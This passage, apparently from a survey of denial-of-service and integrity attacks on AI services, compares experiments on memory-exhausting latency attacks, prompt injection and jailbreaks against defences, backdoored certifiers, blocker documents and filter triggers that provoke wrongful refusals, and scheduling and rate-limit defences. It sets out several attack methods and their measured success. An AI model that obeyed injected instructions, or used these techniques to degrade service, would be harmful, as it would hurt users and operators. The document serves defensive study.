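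The estimate holds only if the system's load stays below 1 − 1/*B* of its capacity, which is about 94% for 16 places, and memory does not run short. If long requests occupied all 16 places, a new request would have to wait for one of them to finish. This did not happen in the experiment, because the total number of requests never exceeded the number of places. Each adversarial request replaced an ordinary one instead of adding to the load.

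Even in this favourable case, the isolation was incomplete, and other users' tokens arrived somewhat more slowly. At every step, the processor reads the KV cache of every request in the batch, and the adversarial requests had very large caches. Wang and colleagues timed the individual operations and found that those that read the cache took longer, while those limited by arithmetic did not.

### How full memory brings the harm back

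Two rules in vLLM cause long waits once the KV cache fills the available memory. First, the engine admits requests in order of arrival, so if the first request in the queue does not fit, all those behind it wait too, even short ones that would fit. Second, if the running requests outgrow the memory, the engine removes the one it admitted most recently. Current versions discard that request's cache and later recompute it from the beginning. In the worst case, recomputation time grows with the square of the text's length, yet a few extra tokens from the attacker can be enough to trigger the removal.

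Wang and colleagues designed an attack called Fill and Squeeze that exploits these rules. It first fills the memory with requests that produce long answers, then keeps it nearly full with shorter, cheaper requests, so that the engine spends much of its time removing and recomputing other users' work. The table gives the average time to first token for ordinary users on a single processor, with the number of removals in brackets. ExtendAttack is an earlier method that disguises parts of a question in a code, which the model then deciphers step by step.

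| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 s (0) | 0.13 s (0) | 0.08 s (0) |
| Engorgio | 0.12 s (0) | 0.13 s (0) | 0.10 s (0) |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 s (1,104) | 3.46 s (3,414) | 1.07 s (89) |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 s (538) | 10.55 s (3,179) | 13.29 s (773) |
| Fill and Squeeze with plain instructions | 11.05 s (618) | 97.83 s (1,367) | 5.31 s (1,098) |
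| Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack | 35.95 s (524) | 104.50 s (1,380) | 16.08 s (506) |

The size of the slowdown depends on what the attack is compared with. Wang and colleagues report that Fill and Squeeze with plain instructions made the first token 75 times slower on Qwen3-8B and 742 times slower on Gemma3-12B than with no attack. The abstract's range of 20 to 280 times compares the new attack with existing ones. In the paper's table, the better version of Fill and Squeeze caused waits about 20 times as long as the strongest existing attack did on Qwen3-8B, 10 times as long on Gemma3-12B and only 1.2 times as long on the DeepSeek model.

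The table also qualifies the claim that ordinary latency attacks do not delay other users. LoopLLM on Qwen3-8B did almost no harm in the isolation test, but here it raised the average wait twelvefold and the tail latency (p99) for the first token from 0.27 to 58 seconds. The delays grew because memory ran out this time, as the 1,104 removals show. Engorgio never caused a removal, and it left the wait for the first token almost unchanged on all three models. The isolation finding therefore applies mainly to servers with free memory, and any attack that uses up the memory can delay other users.

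Further tests by Wang and colleagues support the same conclusion. On Qwen3-8B, the average wait was 3.6 seconds with the filling stage alone and 12.1 seconds with both stages together. The short requests alone never filled the memory and left the wait at 0.1 seconds. An attack of the same strength did no harm when eight processors shared the work. It also failed against Llama 3.1, which had a maximum context of 8,192 tokens and tended to end its answers early.

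The choice of engine can matter as much as the attack. SGLang, another engine, reserves space for up to 4,096 future tokens when it admits a request, so requests can queue even while memory is free. On SGLang, Engorgio raised the average wait on Gemma3-12B to 201 seconds, although it had no effect on the same model on vLLM. LoopLLM raised the wait to 267 seconds, compared with 212 seconds for Fill and Squeeze.

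To time the attack, the attacker has to know how full the memory is. Tokens arrive more slowly as the cache grows, so an outsider can estimate memory use from the gaps between them. Wang and colleagues tested this method on a production service by observing its traffic, without attacking it. Their program identified the level of memory use correctly 77% of the time on one copy of the model, and 68% of the time when a load balancer alternated between two. Fill and Squeeze itself has been tested only in the laboratory, but the estimate it relies on seems to work outside the laboratory too, though less accurately.

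The homework helper is easier to overload when many pupils are using it. On the evening before an exam, their questions fill most of the memory, so a few extra requests from an attacker may be enough to exhaust it. The attacker would have to fill most of the memory alone on a quiet afternoon.

### Why ThinkTrap brought its servers down

ThinkTrap's tests on running servers seem to contradict the isolation finding. Li and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on four consumer graphics cards, allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, and sent 10 adversarial prompts a minute, a rate that commercial services commonly permit. Response times rose steadily from the start. Memory use on the busiest card grew from at most 4 gigabytes to 8, and after about 80 prompts many requests failed or timed out. They report that on a larger server with Ascend processors, even five adversarial requests a minute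 could make responses up to 100 times slower and cut throughput to as little as 1% of normal.

All of these measurements come from the researchers' own servers. In the abstract, Li and colleagues give the 1% figure directly after mentioning commercial services, but they measured only answer length on those services. In their conference slides from February 2026, they attribute the figure to a simulated deployment.

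One likely reason for the difference is the way requests arrived. Wang and colleagues held the number of requests in progress at 16 for their isolation test. Li and colleagues kept adding 10 a minute, whether or not earlier ones had finished. They estimate that each prompt caused about four minutes of computation, so around 40 would be running before the first one ended. This fits their observation that response times rose linearly until about the 40th prompt and then somewhat more slowly. An attacker on the internet is more likely to keep sending requests this way than to wait for earlier ones to finish.

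The small server also had very little capacity. It still slowed down markedly when Li and colleagues limited every answer to 256 tokens, although ten such answers a minute come to only about 43 tokens a second. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, a single user of Qwen3-8B received about 29 tokens a second without an attack, while the server was handling other users too. A machine that struggles with 43 tokens a second would also struggle with a handful of ordinary pupils, so its collapse is weak evidence of how a properly equipped service would cope.

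Li and colleagues ran a model with 70 billion parameters on eight Ascend processors with 64 gigabytes of memory each, so weak hardware cannot explain their results. The serving software handled decoding requests in order of arrival, and the service collapsed after several tens of adversarial prompts, even with a detector for repetitive output. When they changed the scheduler to send each request to the back of the queue after a fixed number of tokens, an attack by a single user no longer brought the service down. This suggests that the order of service was a large part of the problem, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' emphasis on scheduling.

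Memory also contributed, since the small server failed when its cards were nearly full. It cannot be the whole explanation, because responses had slowed long before that. Nobody has run the two attacks on the same server, so how much each cause contributed is unknown. Another pessimistic result comes from Miao and colleagues, who attacked their own service on an A800, a data-centre processor. In extreme cases, the attack exhausted the processor and stopped the service completely.

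### Agents that keep calling tools

An agent may call the model many times to answer one question. Output limits usually apply to each call separately, so the total output can become very large even if every reply stays well below the limit. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes an attack in which a manipulated tool returns the right result but adds text that leads the agent to make many more calls than the task needs. The attack multiplied the cost of a single query by up to 658, and this factor is larger when the task normally needs fewer calls.

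The cost grows faster than the number of calls because the agent sends the whole accumulated text back each time. If the text starts with *s* tokens and each call adds *k*, then *n* calls require the model to take in

*n*·*s* + *k*·*n*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens in total. Suppose the homework helper worked as an agent, with a prompt of 6,000 tokens and 500 more after each call. A question that takes three calls would involve 19,500 tokens. If a manipulated tool stretched this to 60 calls, the total would be about 1.2 million. The number of calls has grown 20 times, and the amount of text 64 times.

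Caching saves the server from recomputing most of this text, but the cache takes up memory. By the 60th call, the text has grown to 35,500 tokens, and its KV cache is about six times as large as at the start. While the agent waits for its tools, the server has to either keep that cache or discard it and recompute it later. Either option can slow responses for other users, because they share the same memory and processors.

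## Experiments with inputs that cause misbehaviour, and with refusing safely

A latency attack mainly makes users wait. Attackers can also target a system's integrity by getting a model to write or do something its operator has forbidden. Refusing often seems to be the safest response to a suspected attack of this kind, but it also withholds the service, so an attacker who can trigger refusals has another way to cause a denial of service.

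### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, a user persuades the model to break its rules. For example, a pupil might talk the homework helper into giving instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that the model reads, such as a web page or a shared worksheet, and the model follows them although the user never asked it to. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intentions the attacker defeats, which are the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection.

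Prompt injection works because the operator's standing instructions, the pupil's question and the retrieved worksheets all reach the model as text in one prompt. Developers therefore train models to rank these sources, so that the operator's instructions outrank the user's and text from a document or tool has no authority. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) calls this ranking an instruction hierarchy. The model learns it from examples, so an unfamiliar input may still get around it. The harm then depends on what the model can do. A helper that only writes text can give a pupil a bad answer, but an agent with access to the school's email could send the pupil's data to a stranger.

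### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Researchers have often tested defences against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had reportedly kept attackers' success rates near zero. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed an input, scored the result and revised the input. They also ran a contest with over 500 human participants. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

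Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, made the same comparison for agents that operate websites. They placed misleading pop-ups on copies of ten real sites and counted how often the agent completed a harmful action, such as typing a password into the attacker's page. The adaptive attacker had a description of the defence and up to ten tries per page.

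| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting (Nasr and colleagues) | Marks the text that the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign (Nasr and colleagues) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| SnapGuard (Zhang and colleagues) | Checks screenshots for signs of an attack | 15.9% | 80.6% |
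| DeAction (Zhang and colleagues) | Checks each action against the user's task | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| WARD-2B (Zhang and colleagues) | Classifies pages as harmful or harmless | 87.0% | 92.0% |

The figures from Zhang and colleagues are for an agent that reads both the screen and the page's code. Most of the defences they tested barely worked even against the fixed pop-ups, which looked like ordinary website notices. SnapGuard was an apparent exception, but its low figure of 15.9% reflected the test's layout more than any ability to recognise an attack. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on the picture's complexity, which the plain borders of the screenshots happened to trigger. The agents ran on a small open model with 8 billion parameters, and a leading commercial model might resist better.

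An adaptive attacker benefits from persistence and from knowing how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues separated the two effects when they attacked MELON, which runs the model a second time with a different task and looks for suspicious repeated actions. Their search succeeded in 76% of cases without any knowledge of how MELON worked and in 95% with full knowledge, so keeping its design secret would have helped only a little.

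Adaptive tests can also underestimate the danger, because their results depend on the attacker's skill. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested MELON, MetaSecAlign and another of the same defences on a small model, and its adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time. Nasr and colleagues' attacks had succeeded between 71% and 96% of the time against these three defences, though with different models. When Nasr and colleagues compared attackers on selected scenarios, their automated search succeeded in 69% of them, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can show that a defence is broken but can never prove it secure.

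They also gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for the safety filters, access to the filter's confidence score, which a live service can hide. The results show that determined attackers can get past these defences, but not how much effort it would take a pupil with only a few hours to spare.

### One attempt and many attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final reply showed no trace of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

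These rates look far lower than those of Nasr and colleagues, but they count single attempts, including people's early experiments. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 8.5% of attempts succeed, an attacker has about an even chance of at least one success within 8 attempts. If 0.5% succeed, that takes 139 attempts. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones are not, since some scenarios are easier than others and people learn from their failures. Still, the number of successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, and the contestants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

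Unlike many real attackers, the contestants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. But most of the models ran with their reasoning switched off, and nobody could build up an attack over several turns. The organisers have repeated the contest with newer models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026.

Automated attackers have since improved. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find attacks by pitting it against models that were learning to resist them. In scenarios from the contest, it found more working attacks on GPT-5.1 than the human contestants had. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. None of the contestants' old attacks worked when replayed against GPT-5.6, but just under 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded when it could adapt them to the new model in the same scenarios.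 On harder sets of attacks and tasks kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks, depending on the set.

This is a large improvement on earlier models, but GPT-Red generated both the training attacks and the test attacks, so a different attacker might find weaknesses that it misses. Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved." A low score can also mean that the attacker was weak. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two earlier trained attackers found no successful attacks on leading models, while GPT-Red did.

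### Checks outside the model

Ordinary program code can enforce some rules without relying on the model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. Of the nine defence setups tested, every one that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in the application's code, which examined each reply before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

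The task suited this kind of check because a program can search a reply for a secret that the operator knows in advance. The homework helper could use the same method to keep a teacher's answer key from pupils, at least when the model copies it in a recognisable form. No operator can list every harmful answer, so for most content the helper still needs a safety filter that makes judgements, with the weaknesses described above.

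Code can also limit an agent's actions. An operator might let the helper search textbooks but never send email, whatever text it has read. It is less clear how well more flexible rules work, such as those that depend on where data came from. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) describes how to test such systems against an attacker who knows the rules, and treats their strength under a strong attack as an open question.

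### What a system can do instead of answering

A helper that flags a question, a document or its own answer as suspect can tell the pupil that it won't answer. It can show her a page from an approved textbook, which is safe as long as outsiders cannot add to the collection. It can drop its tool permissions after reading outside material, so that hidden instructions can affect its replies but not the school's files. It can also pass the conversation to a member of staff.

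Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, give a simple way to compare such fallbacks. Some keep the service available but give worse answers. If the system abstains in a share *a* of cases, the average quality is

(1 − *a*)*u*ₘ + *a*·*u*_f,

where *u*ₘ is the quality of the model's answers and *u*_f that of the fallback's. Other fallbacks keep the quality but need more resources. Because the model always runs first, the average cost per request is then

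*c*ₘ + *a*·*c*_f,

where *c*ₘ is the cost of running the model and *c*_f that of the fallback. A person takes at least seconds over a decision that a model makes in milliseconds, so even a small *a* can dominate the total.

Suppose the helper receives 10,000 messages a day and passes 1% of them to staff, who spend three minutes on each. That takes five hours of staff time a day. If an attacker raises the share to 10%, it takes 50 hours, and a pupil in real distress has to wait behind hundreds of false alarms. Handover therefore needs a limit on the staff time it can use and a separate queue for urgent cases.

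### The cost of wrongly refused requests

Wrongful refusals can outnumber correct ones even when a filter is accurate. If 10 of the helper's 10,000 daily messages are harmful, a filter that blocks all 10 and 1% of the harmless ones will block about 110 messages, about 100 of them harmless.

Measured false-alarm rates can be much higher than 1%. DeAction, the defence that checks each action of a web agent, raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages with an agent that reads the page's code, but in only 5 of 60 with an agent that sees only the screen. Zhang and colleagues also retrained the WARD-2B filter on their own attack pages. The attacks' success rate fell to zero for both agents, but false alarms on legitimate pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the screen-only agent and to 76.7% for the code-reading agent. The filter had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. The zero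 success rate is also uncertain, because it was measured on the fixed pages and not against an attacker who had adapted to the retrained filter.

Commercial developers face the same choice. Anthropic reports that, in a set of coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refuses legitimate ones more often. By contrast, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

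With a fallback, a filter's false alarms can do less harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a filter flags a request to Claude Fable 5 on dangerous biology, the service sends it to Claude Opus 5, which knows less about the subject, so the user still gets an answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports outside tests from when Claude Opus 4.8 was the fallback. The testing company Artificial Analysis saw the service switch models on about 8% of tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. It published one set of scores that included the fallback's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. For a biology class, how much the fallback's answers help could matter more than the filter's accuracy.

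### Refusals that an attacker causes

Lorenz and colleagues studied abstention with a mathematical guarantee. A certifier is a program that tries to prove that no small change to an input, within a set range, could alter a model's classification. If it finds a proof, the system uses the model's answer; otherwise, the system abstains and turns to a fallback. An attacker cannot make a sound certifier prove something false, but can stop it from finding a proof.

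Lorenz and colleagues planted a hidden weakness, or backdoor, in a model during training. They added 1% more training images, each with a small mark in the corner and a random label. The trained model classified ordinary images normally, but its predictions became uncertain when an image contained the mark. In experiments with several models and certifiers, such attacks reduced the share of predictions that the certifier could guarantee by up to 95 percentage points.

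In one test on handwritten digits, the model was trained in a way meant to make such proofs easy, and each pixel could vary by 2% of its range. After the attack, the certifier could guarantee the model's answers on 97.2% of ordinary images, practically the same as before, but on only 33.8% of marked ones. An operator who tested only ordinary images would not have noticed the attack. When training and certification allowed changes of 5%, the attack hardly affected the guarantees, which covered 93.6% of marked images. But a guarantee shows only that an answer is stable, and many of the guaranteed answers must have been wrong, because average accuracy on marked images across all the ranges was 8.8%.

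Most language-model services have no certifier, but attackers can make them refuse by simpler means. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) added a single "blocker" document to a collection of millions that a model used to answer questions. The attacker could query the system and edit that one document, but did not know which model the system used. Depending on the model and settings, the system stopped answering between 28% and 73% of the targeted questions it had previously answered, replying instead that it lacked information or that an answer would be unsafe.

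Pupils would have little reason to suspect an attack, because models often refuse to answer anyway. A teacher can check a wrong answer against a textbook but has nothing to check in a refusal. Shafran and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on an established safety benchmark tended to be easier to block, which makes sense if the benchmark partly rewards reluctance to answer.

However, each document blocked only one question, and the system never retrieved it for the other questions in the test. The models were also mostly small and are now old. On GPT-4o, documents made for that model blocked one of ten questions. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) showed that one planted text can affect several related questions by triggering a model's safety training. In many of its settings, the models refused over 60% of the targeted questions, though these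 models were also older.

An attacker can also target a separate safety filter. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) found short, harmless-looking texts that made the filter Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of ordinary requests. The attacker needed the filter's weights, which are public, and a way to insert the text into the victim's requests, such as by tampering with a shared prompt template. If the homework helper's operator copied such a template from an untrusted source, a few dozen characters could shut out every school. *From Shield to Target* (2026) shows that attackers can also overload safety filters that reason at length before deciding.

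Making a filter stricter therefore protects integrity but also makes this kind of denial of service easier. An operator can limit the damage by controlling who may add documents and by discarding suspicious documents instead of refusing the whole question. Tests should measure how often an attacker can cause a refusal as well as how often they can prevent one.

### Failing open or closed, in numbers

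If pupils send the helper 10,000 messages a day, spread evenly, and its filter is down 0.5% of the time, 50 messages a day arrive while the filter is down. These go unchecked if the filter fails open and unanswered if it fails closed.

If one message in 1,000 would lead to a harmful answer without the filter, failing open lets through 0.05 harmful answers a day, or one every 20 days. Over the same period, failing closed blocks 1,000 messages, of which 999 are harmless. In general, if a share *h* of messages is harmful, failing closed is the better choice when one harmful answer is worse than

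(1 − *h*)/*h*

blocked harmless messages. Here the threshold is 999. A school might well decide that an answer encouraging a child to hurt herself is worse than 999 lost explanations of ice, and that a swear word is not. It could then let different kinds of content fail in different ways.

Assuming that the filter's downtime is spread evenly over the day is unrealistic. A filter that is down 0.5% of the time is down for about seven minutes a day. If heavy traffic causes the failure, those minutes fall in the busiest hour. If a quarter of the day's messages arrive in that hour, the outage affects 300 messages instead of 50.

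An attacker who can keep the filter down 10% of the time raises the number of affected messages to 1,000 a day. If the filter fails open, the attacker can also send harmful requests during those periods, so *h* no longer describes ordinary pupils. If *h* rises to one in ten, the threshold falls from 999 to 9. If the filter fails closed, the same attacker blocks 1,000 messages a day without a jailbreak. An attack therefore strengthens the case for failing closed, but it also increases the damage to availability that failing closed allows.

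If the helper falls back on approved textbook pages while the filter is down, most of the 1,000 pupils still get something useful, and the attacker gains much less from either kind of failure.

### Whether a fallback model keeps the protections

A fallback model may be easier to attack than the main one. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested both models with four kinds of automated jailbreak on 7,826 harmful requests, when Opus 4.8 was the fallback for Fable 5. The strongest adaptive attack got Opus 4.8 to comply with 11.5% of the requests, while Fable 5 was more resistant. Simple disguises almost never worked on either model. Three other models judged by majority vote whether each attack had succeeded. Nasr and colleagues found that such judges can be unreliable, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

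Anthropic's fallback can still serve its purpose. The company chose a model with less biological knowledge, so even a successful jailbreak should yield less dangerous help. That reasoning holds for specialist knowledge but not for most of what worries a school, because even a small model can bully a child or encourage self-harm.

An attack may also work on both models. Pop-ups that Zhang and colleagues had developed against one agent worked unchanged on agents built on two other models. They succeeded in between 83.9% and 94.7% of runs, averaged over the defences and the two kinds of agent. Blocker documents that Shafran and colleagues had made for one small model, however, blocked at most 19% of questions on another, so a second model could often answer a question that a planted document had blocked on the first. But the helper cannot easily distinguish such a refusal from a correct one,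 and if it retries every refusal on a weaker model, a jailbreak that the first model refused may succeed on the second.

Some protections lie outside the model, and an operator can lose them when switching models. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in the company's own app, where each conversation includes standing safety instructions, than through the bare programming interface. A system that switches models without carrying over its standing instructions and filters would lose that benefit. The operator therefore has to test the whole fallback path against an attacker who first triggers the switch and then adapts to the second model.

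Developers have not always made such changes visible to users. Anthropic at first planned for Fable 5 to give less effective help with some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. The software developer Simon Willison describes the resulting outcry on his blog. Anthropic apologised and decided to switch these requests visibly to Opus 4.8 instead. A pupil who sees that the model has changed can at least check the answer or ask again later.

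## Experiments with limits, queues and spare capacity

A safety filter checks content, so it may pass a harmless question that ties up the server for twenty minutes. To contain requests that need a lot of computation, operators limit how much work the system accepts, decide who waits when it is busy, and keep spare machines. Each of these measures also has drawbacks for legitimate users, which recent experiments have begun to measure.

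### Where to put a work budget

A work budget is a fixed limit on the computation that one request, user or stage may use. In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cap. An admission cap limits what enters an expensive stage, and so limits that stage's work. An emission cap limits what leaves the stage, which usually protects only the stages after it.

Suppose the homework helper's retrieval step compares textbook passages in pairs to remove duplicates. If it compares 2,000 passages and then passes the best 10 to the model, the prompt stays short, but the step still makes about two million comparisons. Limiting the step to 100 passages would cap the work at 4,950 comparisons.

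Object detectors have a similar step, which compares overlapping boxes and discards duplicates. In an independent test that the survey describes, researchers lowered the cap on reported objects from 300 to 10. Under four attacks, the number of boxes fell from 152–300 to 6–8, close to the normal 5. But the software applied the cap after the comparisons, so the test does not show that the attacks took up any less time.

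A language model takes one decoding step to produce each output token, so a limit on output length also caps the work of decoding. The helper needs a separate limit on prompt length to cap the work of prefill.

Software outside the model has to enforce the limit. In one study that Gu and colleagues cover, instructing a model to reason concisely shortened its responses by about 48%, but the model can exceed the requested length and an attacker may be able to change the instruction. Training a model to reason more briefly also lowers the average length without guaranteeing a maximum.

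### A cap inside an object tracker

The SlowTrack attack on driving software works even when the detector reports at most 500 objects per frame, because phantom objects accumulate in the tracker from one frame to the next. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the cap inside the tracker. Before each of the tracker's three matching steps, it limits the tracks and detections to about the number that 99% of normal frames need. In the main test, this left at most 564 pairs to compare per frame.

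TrackShield also monitors the tracker for unusual growth. If the growth persists, it deletes any track that meets at least two of three conditions: it is new, it has rarely matched a detection, or its detection confidence is low.

| Condition | Average tracking time | Frames that missed a 50 ms deadline |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 3.27 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 139.90 ms | 100% |
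| Attack, monitoring and deletion only | 44.18 ms | 100% |
| Attack, caps only | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

The 50-millisecond deadline covers the whole pipeline, including the detector. The researchers chose it because the pipeline exceeded the more common limit of 33 milliseconds even without an attack.

TrackShield restored the speed but not the accuracy. In a separate replay of 400 frames, real objects appeared 12,075 times. The tracker missed 3,860 of these appearances without an attack. Under attack, it missed 8,263 and reported 189,508 false ones. With TrackShield, it reported fewer than 50 false ones but missed 12,047 real ones. While the alarm lasts, TrackShield deletes every new track, including those of real objects.

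With this defence, a car would receive reports that arrive on time but show an almost empty road. Gu and colleagues argue that timely output, even if degraded, gives the car's other safety mechanisms a chance to respond, whereas a stalled tracker leaves the car acting on old information. But the car can respond safely only if the alarm also reaches a part of the system that can slow the car.

Even without an attack, tracking took about a third longer with TrackShield, and the tracker missed 147 more appearances at the recommended sensitivity. At the most sensitive setting, it missed 9,938 in total. With another tracker, TrackShield reduced tracking time under attack only from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds, because a step that runs before the caps took 10.85 seconds.

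### Limits on requests, tokens and time

A limit on requests per account stops a flood from that account, but it counts a latency attack, which is designed to draw a very long answer, the same as a simple question. A limit on tokens accounts for the difference. However, the length of an answer isn't known in advance, so the server must either count the tokens after the work is done or reserve the maximum at the start. Reserving the maximum may block a user who has asked several questions that need only short answers.

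Miao and colleagues tested several controls against their attack on reasoning models in a simulated service. One measure of the attack's effect was 2.2 for ordinary traffic and 17.4 under attack. Per-user limits helped only a little. Blocking the attacker's network address helped until the attacker began changing addresses, when the measure reached 19.3. Address blocking can also shut out a whole school if its pupils share one address.

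Capping the output length reduced the measure to 6.2, still nearly three times the normal level. An output cap stops endless answers and repetitive loops, whether an attacker or a fault in the model causes them. It also cuts off legitimate long answers, such as a pupil's proof that needs one more page. A system called PD3F ends excessive answers early and schedules requests by their estimated resource use. According to the survey, it increased the capacity available to users during an attack by up to 500% across six models.

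*Bounded Autonomy* (2026) limits an agent's total resource use across many calls by putting the budget in the program that runs the agent. This program keeps a record of resource use that the attacker cannot alter. The attacker may still try to exhaust the budget. If a manipulated page caused a pupil's agent to use up its budget, she would lose her half-finished task, but the other pupils would be safe.

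Timeouts end requests that hang because of an attack or a broken component, but they also end legitimate requests that are slow. They free capacity only if the server stops processing the request. In the Microsoft case described earlier, machines kept processing requests after the front end had stopped waiting.

### Deciding who waits

Fair queuing prevents one user from taking most of a shared server. *Equinox* (2025) describes the Virtual Token Counter, which adds up the input and output tokens each user has consumed and serves those with the lowest totals first. An attacker using one account quickly falls behind everyone else, but so does a teacher preparing worksheets for a whole year group. The attacker can get a hundred shares by using a hundred accounts, because the counter treats each account as a separate user.

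*Equinox* points out that requests with equal token counts can use very different amounts of resources. Under the memory formula of Nie and colleagues, with chunks of 500 tokens, a request with a 500-token prompt and a 1,900-token answer takes up about two and a half times as much memory over its lifetime as one with the lengths reversed. An attacker who uses short prompts to trigger long answers therefore gets more than a fair share under a scheduler that counts all tokens equally.

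Serving urgent requests first, such as a message from a pupil in distress, protects them but may leave other requests waiting a very long time. In *Scheduling the Unschedulable*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a simulated provider with mostly long requests to compare giving short requests priority with alternating between short and long ones. The table gives the response time that 90% of requests did not exceed.

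| Order of service | Short requests | Long requests |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 10.3 s | 48.5 s |
| Short requests favoured | 7.5 s | 104.6 s |
| Short and long in turn | 7.0 s | 56.9 s |

Taking turns helped short requests slightly more than favouring them did, and it delayed long requests far less. A school that wants quick replies for pupils may therefore not need to double the wait for teachers' longer jobs.

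### Deciding whom to turn away

If demand stays above capacity, the queue keeps growing no matter how it is ordered. The operator then has to add capacity, simplify answers across the whole product, or shed load. Yuan and colleagues tested four ways to shed load on the client side, before requests reach the provider. The main policy first delays long requests, then rejects the longest, and rejects somewhat shorter ones only if the overload gets worse. All four policies spare short requests. In the table, a useful request is one that finishes before its deadline, and the rejections are averages per run.

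| Policy | Useful requests per second, mixed load | Rejections | Useful requests per second, mostly long requests | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the longest first | 4.3 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 14.0 |
| Mildly delay all but the short | 1.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Harshly reject all but the short | 3.9 | 17.0 | 2.0 | 29.2 |
| Target long before very long | 1.4 | 10.4 | 0.8 | 10.6 |

Under the mixed load, rejecting the longest requests first preserved about three times as much useful work per second as mild delay. When most requests were long, it preserved about twice as much, and harsh rejection preserved slightly more than that. But each figure comes from only five runs, and the results varied too much to tell whether longest-first or harsh rejection was better.

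The choice of measure also favours rejection. Under the mixed load, mild delay rejected no requests, and all of them met their deadlines. It scored badly because it was much slower, with 95% of requests finishing within 21.5 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds under the longest-first policy. A teacher with a long job might prefer the slower service. With mostly long requests, however, mild delay left 12% of requests unfinished, so it lost that advantage.

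The longest-first policy depends on predicting how long each answer will be. Yuan and colleagues found that random errors of up to 60% in these predictions did little harm under the mixed load. In a latency attack, however, the attacker deliberately makes requests with long answers look short. The policy never rejects requests it predicts will have short answers, so it would let these through. The simulation did not include such an attacker.

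Circuit breakers and retry delays act on the programs that send requests. A circuit breaker stops calls to a component after repeated failures and later sends a test request to check for recovery. If the helper's retrieval service breaks, a circuit breaker can let the helper answer quickly without textbook passages instead of making every pupil wait for a timeout. But a circuit breaker also blocks requests that would have succeeded, so an attacker whose requests reliably fail could trip a shared one and cut off everybody.

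Retries with growing random delays prevent retry storms. Suppose 300 pupils lose their connection at once and their browsers all retry after two seconds. A server that handles 10 requests per second then receives 300 together. If the browsers instead choose random delays of up to a minute, about 5 requests arrive per second. Each further failure lengthens the range of delays, so an unlucky pupil may still be waiting long after the service has recovered. Attackers can ignore the delays, so the server still needs its own limits.

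Gu and colleagues' summary of defences against latency attacks does not include retry delays or circuit breakers, although both are common in other network services.

### What a global limit costs

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence called Bounded Escalation against the GateDrain attack, which makes small devices send more of their inputs to a shared cloud model. The defence controls how many requests reach the cloud, rather than trying to recognise manipulated images.

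Its first part is a limit per account. Each account can save up *b* permits and receives *r* new ones per second, so in *t* seconds it can send at most

*b* + *r*·*t*

requests. An attacker with *n* accounts can send *n* times as many. The defence therefore also reserves places in the queue for logged-in users and serves them first. An optional global limit applies the same formula to all anonymous users together, so that creating more accounts gains the attacker nothing.

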